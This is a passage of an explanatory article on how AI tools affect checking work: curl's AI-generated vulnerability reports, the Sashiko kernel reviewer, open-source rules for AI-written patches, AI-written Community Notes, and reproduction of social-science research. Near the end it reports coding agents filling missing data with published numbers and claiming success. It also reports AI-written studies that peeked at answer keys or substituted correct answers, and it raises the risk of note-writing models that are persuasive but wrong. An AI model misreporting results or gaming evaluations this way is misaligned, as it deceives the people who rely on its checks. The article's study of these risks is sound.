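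The tools are worse at judging how much a flaw matters. In May a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

Code can still have flaws when one tool finds none. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security had anything left to report in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE, which sells a competing tool, then sent 29 reports. Six led to CVEs, the public records that identify security vulnerabilities. AISLE chose to publicise a success, but the result suggests that different tools miss different flaws.

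Each accurate report creates more work, because someone has to confirm the problem, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code, and write a public advisory. By late May Stenberg was spending almost all day on this and worried about the rest of the team. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that this was possibly their best decision in a long while. They caught up on other work and rested. No emergency came up, although it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

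curl had published 45 CVEs by mid-September 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 18 September. It published 24 more with its October release. One was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years, which Anthropic found, according to the email of 14 November. An attacker could use it to run code on a victim's machine, but only after a long series of unlucky events.

On 26 October the curl team began handling low- and medium-severity reports, which made up over 90% of reports in recent years, in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this lets more people share the work, though each report takes as much work as before. It also gives attackers a little longer to exploit a known flaw before users have the fix, so more serious reports stay private. Maintainers mark each new public report as awaiting assessment, and anyone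 can comment on it. People can also argue for changing the verdict afterwards, according to *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026).

A free scanning service that curl had joined sent the project a batch of 45 reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Over 90% of the reports therefore identified a real problem, but most described problems no user had ever had. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

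People often tell Stenberg to ignore AI reports. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. The team also can't dismiss a minor vulnerability by declining to issue a CVE, because the reporter can appeal and have somebody else issue it. Instead, the team has raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, to spend less time on combinations of options that no real program would use.

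By 5 December curl had 19 more CVEs ready to publish, which would bring the year's total to about 88. According to that day's weekly email, another 25 findings had arrived from Anthropic and would have to wait until after the release. The team was also adapting 43 security patches for three older curl versions it still supports.

### AI reviewers on kernel patches

AI can also check patches for flaws before anyone accepts them. curl's maintainers use AI review bots but still approve every contribution themselves. Since early 2026, an AI system called Sashiko has reviewed patches sent to the kernel's main mailing list, with Google paying for the computing. It checks each patch in several stages for different kinds of problems, such as security flaws or mistakes in how parts of the kernel run at the same time.

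According to its documentation, Sashiko was tested on 1,000 recent patches with a "Fixes" line, each of which repaired a bug that people had let through. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of those bugs. Human reviewers were bound to score zero because the test included only bugs they had missed, but Sashiko's developers suggest on this basis that its result is in some sense above human level. The test shows that Sashiko could catch many bugs that now get past reviewers, but it doesn't measure how many it would miss among the bugs that reviewers catch.

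False alarms are harder to measure. Sashiko's developers estimate the false-alarm rate to be within 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks, and say that most of those cases are debatable. Kernel developers disagree about whether false alarms are a serious problem. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that in March 2026 Morton proposed requiring developers to respond to Sashiko's comments on their memory-management patches. Other maintainers, including Lorenzo Stoakes, objected.

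Morton pointed out that Sashiko found actual bugs about 60% of the time. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026), Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that found bugs, not the share of comments that were correct. The difference can be large. If each review made five comments and 60% of reviews contained exactly one correct comment, only 12% of comments would be correct, and the patch's author would have to investigate all of them to find out which.

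Sashiko also reads the code around a patch, so it may report old bugs that the patch did not introduce. According to LWN's summary of Exelbierd's analysis, most reviews contain no such reports, but those that do often contain several. Somebody who wants to fix one line may then feel obliged to fix a whole file.

Some developers find this worthwhile. In an LWN comment titled *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) reports that Sashiko found six things worth changing in one series of patches, including a few small bugs. He thinks reading its comments takes about as much effort as answering a maintainer's questions, which don't always reveal a problem either.

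iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, points to a different risk. People tend to assume that a false alarm only wastes time, but a convincing one can lead a developer to change correct code and add a bug. The curl report that had its problem backwards could have done exactly this. Testing Sashiko only on old bugs would not reveal the effect. Researchers would also have to follow what developers did in response to its comments.

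### Rules for AI-written patches

Projects have tried several ways to limit the work that AI-written patches create for reviewers. The mildest is asking contributors to disclose their use of AI. In a 2025 debate reported by LWN, kernel developers struggled to decide what people should disclose. Sasha Levin asked whether using code completion would count, and Steven Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure whenever AI created an algorithm. Under the kernel's current guidelines, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool, and only a person can sign off on the patch.

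Disclosing AI use doesn't reduce the amount of code to review. Reviewers also consider who submits it. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reports that many AI-assisted kernel patches come from people the developers have never heard of. Two large sets from well-respected developers were received rather differently. Experienced developers are more likely to notice AI's mistakes, and other developers expect them to stay and fix whatever breaks.

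The Rust programming language project adopted much stricter rules in 2026. Its main repository had 1,281 open pull requests that August, and its queue, like Mathlib's, had been growing since before AI. Nelson (2026) writes in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea, and AI doesn't save any of that work.

The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows people to use AI to study code or check it, but strictly limits code that AI has created:

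- **A willing reviewer.** The author must find someone who agrees to review AI-created code before opening the pull request.
- **Low risk.** The change must be extremely unlikely to affect soundness, Rust's guarantee that the compiler will reject programs that could corrupt memory. Members of the Rust organisation are exempt, but the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption.
- **Tests and understanding.** The change must have thorough tests, however hard they are to write, and both author and reviewer must fully understand the code.
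- **A limit on the total.** If AI creates more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks, no more can go in until the share falls below half, with a pause of at least ten days.

A maintainer-approved AI bot may comment on anyone's pull request. Its comments cannot block a change unless a human reviewer endorses them, and its review cannot replace a human one.

The policy states that many of its rules are unenforceable. It is meant to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them, and it reserves formal penalties for those who lie. It also tells reviewers not to treat writing style as evidence, because people writing in a second language are among the most likely to be wrongly accused.

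In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a discussion on a Rust forum, a contributor with more than 100 accepted pull requests objects that the rules treat AI-assisted work as inferior regardless of its merits. The complaint is reasonable from someone with that record, but Rust has too few reviewers to judge each contribution on its merits.

Other projects decide whom to trust before they look at any code. In early 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project using it keeps a public list of people vouched for by trusted members, and can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. It can also list people it has barred, and projects can share their lists. Vouching for a person once takes much less time than reviewing everything they might send. But newcomers without contacts will find it harder to start, and Jia Tan would have had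 no trouble getting vouched for.

Some projects accept no code from outsiders. SQLite, a widely used database, has long published its code without accepting patches from the public. The drawing library tldraw began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests in January 2026, largely because of AI-written ones. Refusing outside code protects maintainers' time, but the project loses people who might have become maintainers.

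curl's experience suggests that this loss can be large. By 21 November, Stenberg's weekly email reported, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year. Only 14 had made ten or more commits, and five of those were newcomers. Many contributors clearly used AI. The quality varied, and some people pasted in long AI-written explanations of changes they didn't seem to understand. curl therefore limits everyone to two open pull requests at a time, as the email of 24 October explains. The limit applies whether or not they use AI, so nobody has to work out who did.

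GDAL, a library for geographic data, had a worse experience. In February 2026 it joined several related projects in requiring contributors to review AI output themselves before submitting it. Two months later GDAL maintainer Rouault called the policy "mostly a failure" in a message to other developers, *AI slope reaching our projects* (2026). He thought that even careful contributors who read every line often lacked the experience to see what was wrong, which was why they had needed AI. He also had to ask contributors to cut most of their tests, whereas he used to beg them to write a few.

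His argument is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a human in the loop. Mathlib and Rust also require contributors to understand what they submit, but people who don't understand it may sincerely believe they do. Rouault had come to favour a ban on AI-generated code but saw no realistic way to enforce one. He expected many people to lie, which would leave reviewers unsure when to be especially sceptical.

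Praliaskouski (2026), replying to Rouault, recommended having an AI reviewer check contributions first. PostGIS, a related database project, had used one for some years and had little trouble handling submissions. Neither message includes measurements, and the projects may receive different kinds of contributions. But an AI reviewer can at least tell an inexperienced author about a mistake before a maintainer spends time on it.

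### Sharing audits with cargo-vet

Users of open-source software also have to decide whether to trust code that other people have already accepted. Even a modest Rust program may include several hundred packages, because packages rely on other packages. Few teams can read all of them, and teams that try often read the same code as other teams. Mozilla's cargo-vet lets organisations share the results of their reviews.

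An auditor reads one version of a package and records that it meets a standard. "Safe to run" means that developers can run it on their own computers without unexpected harm. "Safe to deploy" also covers use in a finished product that may receive input from attackers. An auditor can also certify just the changes between two versions, which makes updates much quicker to check.

For example, Google might audit version 1.0 of a 20,000-line package, and Mozilla might audit the changes between 1.0 and 1.1. A small company that accepts both organisations' audits and wants to use version 1.2 has to read only what changed after 1.1, perhaps 300 lines. If one of its developers adds a version that the audits don't cover, the CI check fails. A team can start using cargo-vet without auditing all its existing packages, because the tool puts them on a list of exemptions to work through later.

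Auditors read the package that users will download, which can differ from the code in its public repository, as the XZ releases did. But the audit record doesn't show how carefully an auditor read the code. A competent developer approved the code behind Heartbleed and might well have certified it as safe to deploy.

If 50 companies rely on one shared audit, a flaw that the auditor missed can reach all 50. A second audit by a different organisation would reduce this risk but would use some of the time that sharing saved. Each company can at least choose which auditors to trust, whereas Community Notes has to reach one decision for all of X's users, many of whom distrust one another.

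## Community Notes: AI-written notes rated by people who usually disagree

Any Community Notes contributor on X can write a short note that corrects a post or adds context, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone if contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. X's staff do not choose which notes to show. Wikipedia's editors can argue about a disputed sentence and appeal to a rule on sources, but Community Notes contributors rate each note separately, and an algorithm uses their ratings to determine whether they agree.

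The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested similar systems.

### Scoring a note

At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so a group of like-minded people could get one through by rating it together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule and is still the core of the system. It predicts each rating as follows:

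predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm has no information about which side a rater is on. It finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and raters who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint values. In practice these match political leanings fairly closely. X shows a note if its helpfulness term reaches 0.40.

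The algorithm also penalises large values, and in the 2022 version the penalty on helpfulness was five times the penalty on viewpoint. So when a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the algorithm tended to attribute their ratings to that viewpoint rather than to the note's helpfulness.

Suppose two notes each get ten ratings, all helpful. Note A's ratings all come from one side, and note B gets five from each side. For simplicity, let the overall average be 0.2, every rater's leniency 0, and the raters' viewpoints +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The last two terms of the formula must then supply the remaining 0.8 for both notes. Let h be the note's helpfulness and v its viewpoint.

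- **Note A:** every rater is at +1, so h + v = 0.8. Many pairs of values fit. The penalty, 0.15h² + 0.03v², is smallest when v is five times h, which gives h = 0.13 and v = 0.67.
- **Note B:** the two sides require h + v = 0.8 and h − v = 0.8. Only h = 0.8 and v = 0 fit both.

Only note B passes, although both would have passed under the old rule. If ten people from the other side also find note A helpful, its helpfulness rises to 0.8 and X shows it. If they all find it unhelpful, its helpfulness comes to 0.3, which is still too low.

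The real algorithm has more steps. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the algorithm subtracts the overall average, leniency and viewpoint from each rating, and that a note's score is roughly the average of what remains. The penalty pulls this average towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings, so a good note that few people rate can fail even if they all like it.

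Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in a survey. People who saw notes selected by the method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes selected by the old rule. The 41% figure may be too high because Twitter used the same survey to choose the algorithm. In a later survey, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the figure was 26%.

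### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

The notes that X shows seem accurate, at least on one well-documented subject. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Raters can check claims about vaccines in many authoritative sources, so the figure may be lower for breaking news.

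Between January 2021 and January 2025, X showed only 8.3% of the notes people had written, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a study in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that between September 2025 and March 2026, half of the notes that got a verdict got it within about six hours, but one in ten took nearly two days.

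Once a note appears, people share the post less. Twitter's own experiment found that users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost those posts. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies, which found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared and a 62% reduction in spread, respectively. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that when the programme expanded, engagement fell in parallel for misleading and non-misleading posts, which gives no sign that the notes caused the drop. The results are compatible, because a note that arrives after most people have seen a post can only affect later sharing.

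### Models write, people decide

Writing notes faster would help reduce the delay. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both language models and people write notes, but only people rate them. Several of these researchers worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that the public trusts notes because of who evaluates them, so who writes them matters much less. They also proposed training models on the ratings, so the models learn what people on different sides find helpful.

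X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who run the system, describe how it keeps raters from being overwhelmed by drafts. A new AI writer must first pass automatic tests on 50 notes that no rater sees. Nearly all the links must work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and enough of the notes must address the post's claim without giving an opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating. The tests do not establish whether a cited source supports the note. Citations that did not support the text were the most common problem with AI text on Wikipedia.

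After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its results. X takes the number of the writer's notes that raters found helpful, subtracts the number they found unhelpful, and divides by the total, leaving out most notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer scoring 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% can submit 500. If raters rejected eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit falls to two. Wasting raters' time therefore reduces how much a writer can submit, whereas someone who sends curl a false report from a new account faces no such penalty.

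The largest AI writer is the Community Notes team's own Community Writer, based on the Grok models. It drafts several notes for a post, selects the most promising, and discards those that other models predict will fail. It also monitors the ratings and may delete a note after as few as three ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% only by people, so AI was covering many posts on which people had proposed no notes.

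### Whether AI notes are better

Purnell found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The rates aren't directly comparable, because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Their own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes over three months. On those posts, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Most people who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them the same rating. The rest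 preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

Raters praised the AI notes more often than the human-written ones for good sources and neutral language. When they criticised a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, much as some AI-written patches correctly solve a problem nobody has. These unnecessary notes often came from the model taking a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

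### Agreement is not truth

The scoring formula has no term for whether a note is true. Agreement between opponents is useful evidence of accuracy because each side has a reason to look for mistakes that favour the other. It is much weaker evidence when a mistake favours neither side, such as a wrong date or a source that doesn't say what the note claims. People on both sides may approve such a note because it reads well and they haven't opened the link.

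Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that models trained to earn high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. This risk now applies to the Community Writer, whose developers trained one of its models on what people had found helpful and use predicted ratings to choose between drafts. It has some protection, including a check that compares images in a post with screenshots of the cited sources. But Purnell, Miller and colleagues, and Li and Bakker all judged AI notes mainly by their ratings. None of them had fact-checkers test whether the notes were true, so a model that became more persuasive but no more accurate would have looked like an improvement. The 97% figure predates AI writers, so it doesn't show whether their notes are accurate.

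A mistake can also recur across many notes if they come from the same system. Indicator, a news site that covers Community Notes, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's Keith Coleman replied that the growing number of these notes shows that people clearly value them. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that AI notes are unwelcome, but it relies on the same ratings that determine which notes become visible.

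Requiring agreement also keeps good notes from appearing. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were really helpful. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every realistic condition they tried. In a smaller simulation where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two simulations differed in other ways, but the gap suggests much of the loss comes from having too few ratings. They also found a small minority of dishonest raters could block many helpful notes.

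### Running out of ratings

A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten. AI writers had helped raise the number of notes X showed each day by 86% in about a year, but volunteers still had to rate each of those notes.

Purnell calculated that raters supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed and 908 for each human note it showed. Purnell assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, which gives about 7.6 hours of volunteers' time per AI note shown. Much of that time went to notes that X never showed, and ten ratings would take only 15 minutes, but one person could open many cited sources in 7.6 hours.

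Purnell also estimated that X would show about 6,200 more AI notes, roughly doubling the total, if people rated all the neglected ones. The estimate assumes the neglected notes are as good as those that got a verdict. Raters can skip a note they think is pointless, so the true number is probably lower.

Asking people to improve AI drafts used even more of their time. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions made the notes better, but very few of the notes passed:

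| Type of note | Share that reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 9.0% | 23 |
| Written by AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The system treats each revision as a new note, so it has to collect ratings again. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some information from earlier ratings by using people who rated both versions to estimate how the others would have responded.

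Giving some raters more influence can also reduce the number of ratings needed. Goyal and colleagues give more weight to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, better match the quality estimates derived from everyone's ratings. On widely rated notes, this reached the same accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Nobody has an independent measure of a note's quality, so accuracy here means agreement with the score the note would eventually get. The method could therefore give less weight to a specialist who keeps noticing errors that everyone else misses.

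People may also be submitting fewer ratings. Indicator describes research that found note requests, contributors, notes and ratings fell significantly in the three months after Grok launched on X. People who can ask a chatbot whether a post is true have less reason to request or rate a note, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the decline.

### AI output that raters could judge

This kind of scoring suits short pieces of writing on divisive subjects, where readers can see the likely faults themselves. For example, supporters and opponents of a new law would each notice if an AI-written summary of the arguments left out their best one, so a summary that both accept is probably fair. Ratings could also help decide whether an AI system should have commented at all, since raters seem to recognise jokes and opinions that models take literally. Many people would have to rate many items,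 because the algorithm needs a history of ratings to estimate viewpoints.

Rating by people who usually disagree would work badly for proofs and code. Whether someone notices a gap in a proof depends much more on what they know and how carefully they read than on their politics. Ten programmers with very different opinions could all have approved the code behind Heartbleed. Research claims fall in between. Raters could judge whether an AI-written summary of a drug trial is clear and even-handed, but somebody would still have to open the trial report to check the numbers.

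## Reproduction games: teams rechecking published research with and without AI

Readers need the data and code behind a published result to check its calculations. In the social sciences, teams of researchers now meet for a day at a time to do this checking. An experiment at some of these meetings tested whether AI helps.

### Three ways to check an empirical claim

Suppose a study of 2,000 households reports that a cash grant raised school attendance by four percentage points. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three ways to check such a claim:

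- **Reproduction:** run the same analysis on the same data and see whether it gives four points again.
- **Robustness:** analyse the same data in other reasonable ways, for example by adjusting for the parents' education, and see whether the result stays similar.
- **Replication:** ask the same question with new data, for example by offering the grant in another district.

A claim that passes all three still lacks the certainty of a formal proof. Rerunning the code cannot reveal that schools recorded attendance wrongly. Analysts can try only some of the reasonable analyses. Even if the grant works, a replication with an 80% chance of detecting the effect will fail by chance one time in five. People also disagree about what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, judged one set of replications by thirteen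 methods and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Reproduction usually takes fewer resources than robustness checks or replication. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association. One large robustness project used at least five analysts for each of its 100 papers. Replication can take years because somebody has to collect new data. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions a psychology project that needed more than five years to replicate 100 studies.

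### The Institute for Replication's games

The Institute for Replication organises one-day reproduction games, at which teams run the code behind published papers, look for mistakes in it, and reanalyse the data or add new data. Most participants are PhD students or researchers with a doctorate. Its *Games & Events* lists 85 games in more than 25 countries, with over 3,000 researchers participating.

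Teams have only a day, and they can waste part of it. In *Replication Games*, a retrospective on the EA Forum, a participant complains that two groups changed an experiment in exactly the same way, which made much of the work redundant. The participant suggests a prestigious event open only to teams that have reliably completed good replications.

The Institute also had 67 teams reproduce 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that the results depended heavily on where the teams started:

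| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Authors often shared the code for the last step of their analysis but not the code that cleaned the data and excluded participants. Teams found at least one error or reporting problem in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had a problem that could affect the results or their interpretation.

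Clear instructions seemed to help. Of the packages with a clear guide to the files, 87.5% reproduced fully from the final data, compared with about half of the others. The groups were small, and authors who write clear guides may also write better code.

### Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) first reported the experiment with AI in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. The final version appeared in 2026, and some of its counts differ from those in the first.

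The organisers held seven games between February and November 2024, with 288 researchers in 103 teams. They grouped people by statistical software (Stata or R) and by whether they attended in person, and within those groups randomly assigned them to teams of about three. They then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT, and could not read the paper or look at its code and data themselves.

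The organisers used twelve papers in all. Each event had one paper for Stata users and one for R users, both with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. Errors that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a main variable, counted as major.

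| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (researchers) | 33 (92) | 35 (93) | 35 (103) |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The times cover only teams that succeeded. A few slow teams raised the AI-assisted average. In the 2025 version, the median time was 72 minutes for AI-assisted teams, 78 for human-only teams and 168 for AI-led teams.

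ChatGPT gave the AI-assisted teams no clear advantage, and they found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. They may have followed its suggestions instead of reading the code closely, or the human-only teams may have tried harder because they felt their skills were being tested. In an analysis in the 2025 version, the gap appeared only among Stata users, so it may not hold more generally. The results for minor errors deserve less weight because the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and in the 2025 version the human-only teams were ahead, at 1.42 to 0.94.

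On average, a team missed about 85% of the known errors, and even the human-only teams must have missed more than half. These researchers had most of a day for one paper and instructions to look for mistakes, while a journal referee often has less time and may never open the code.

### What newer models changed

The AI-led result is badly out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Today's coding agents can install software, run an analysis and fix it when it breaks.

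Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the code and data from 54 papers and had them work without human help. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got every tested result right for 78% of the papers, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, for 36%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 37% from the games, because the papers were different. The benchmark also left out results that differed across three manual runs.

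It included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. Without the published paper, both agents recognised all ten. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code recognised only 63% and Codex 90%. When the prompt asked for the defensible analysis closest to the published one, the rates were 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. Ten tasks are too few for precise percentages, but this is a serious fault in a checker, because it can report a successful reproduction when the dataset is missing.

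As a simple precaution, an agent can run the code without seeing the paper, and an ordinary program can then compare its output with the published numbers. Withholding the paper would reduce accuracy only slightly, since access to it raised Claude Code's score across all tasks from 93.4% to 94.5%.

People also work faster with the newer agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small randomised study in which five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half of them from a set published by the Institute for Replication. Working by hand took 2.1 times as long as working with Codex and GPT-5.4. Five of the 25 manual attempts hit the three-hour limit, but none of the assisted ones did. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of the assisted attempts. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or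 how many coding errors people noticed, so it cannot show whether AI assistance still leads people to miss major errors.

AI has become much better at finding errors on its own. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers with planted errors, as part of a project that had generated 1,000 such papers with AI. The best models found less than a third of the errors in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single planted error. Checkers found a smaller share when a paper had several errors, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

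Using AI to check thousands of papers creates a backlog of flagged articles for people to review. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, or mistakes by the workflow. If a person needed half an hour to judge each flagged article, reviewing them all would take 1,730 hours, or most of a working year.

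The workflow also ran a robustness check that earlier researchers had demonstrated on nine articles. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign, so someone still has to decide whether the change affects the article's conclusion.

### SCORE: using forecasts to choose what to check

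If people cannot check every claim, they need a way to choose. This was the purpose of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers took part. It sampled claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and checked some of them in all three ways:

| Check | Papers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 | 74% reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
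| Robustness | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | 164 | 49% replicated by the most common criterion |

The reproduction figure leaves out most papers, because only 24% of the 600 that researchers examined had data available. The Center for Open Science also reports that measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A paper that passes a reproduction check may therefore be little more likely than others to hold up in a replication, which takes more work.

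SCORE tested how well people and automated methods could predict which claims would replicate. One group of experts discussed each claim in a structured way, and another traded on a prediction market, where prices reflect how likely the traders think an outcome is. By their best measures, the discussion group was right 76% of the time and the traders 78%. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.

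Later machine forecasts did somewhat better. Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, describes a competition with three rounds of forecasts. In the first, no team beat a forecaster who gave every claim a 50% chance. All 15 teams beat that standard in the second round, but only eight of 15 did in the third. The forecasts still separated stronger claims from weaker ones:

| Round | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
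|---|---|---|
| Second | 78% | 33% |
| Third | 61% | 29% |

These figures use each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, so they probably make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. The third round also had only 41 claims.

Suppose a funder has 100 claims, half of which would fail to replicate, and can afford 20 replications. If it chose claims at random, it would find about ten failures. If it chose the 20 with the lowest forecasts, it would find about 14, at the third round's rate, which is a useful gain for very little money. But 39% of the top-rated claims failed too, so the funder should also test a random sample of those.

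The funder should also consider what depends on each claim. Let p be the chance a claim would fail, L the loss from relying on it if it is wrong, and C the cost of a reliable check. Checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than C. If a replication costs $50,000, a claim with a 70% chance of failing isn't worth checking when only $20,000 depends on it. A claim with a 20% chance of failing is well worth checking if it guides a $5 million programme, because the expected loss is $1 million.

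Forecasts may be less accurate for AI-written papers. The competition's models learned from past replications of human-written papers, and AI may make different mistakes. If AI writers were trained on the forecasts, they could learn to make weak claims look replicable, much as a Community Notes writer might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong.

### When AI writes the research

Reproducing an AI-written paper should take little work, because an agent can record every step from the raw data to the final table. In SCORE, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the authors had shared both data and code, compared with 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A journal could automatically rerun the analysis in each AI-written submission from the raw data and return any that failed to reproduce before a person spent time on them.

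In some fields, AI can repeat the study too. A machine-learning experiment is a computer program, so replicating it requires computing power but no new participants. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes an agent trained for this work that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers outside its training set.

Code can run without errors and still give a meaningless result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. An AI editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Rerunning any of them would probably have given the same misleading numbers.

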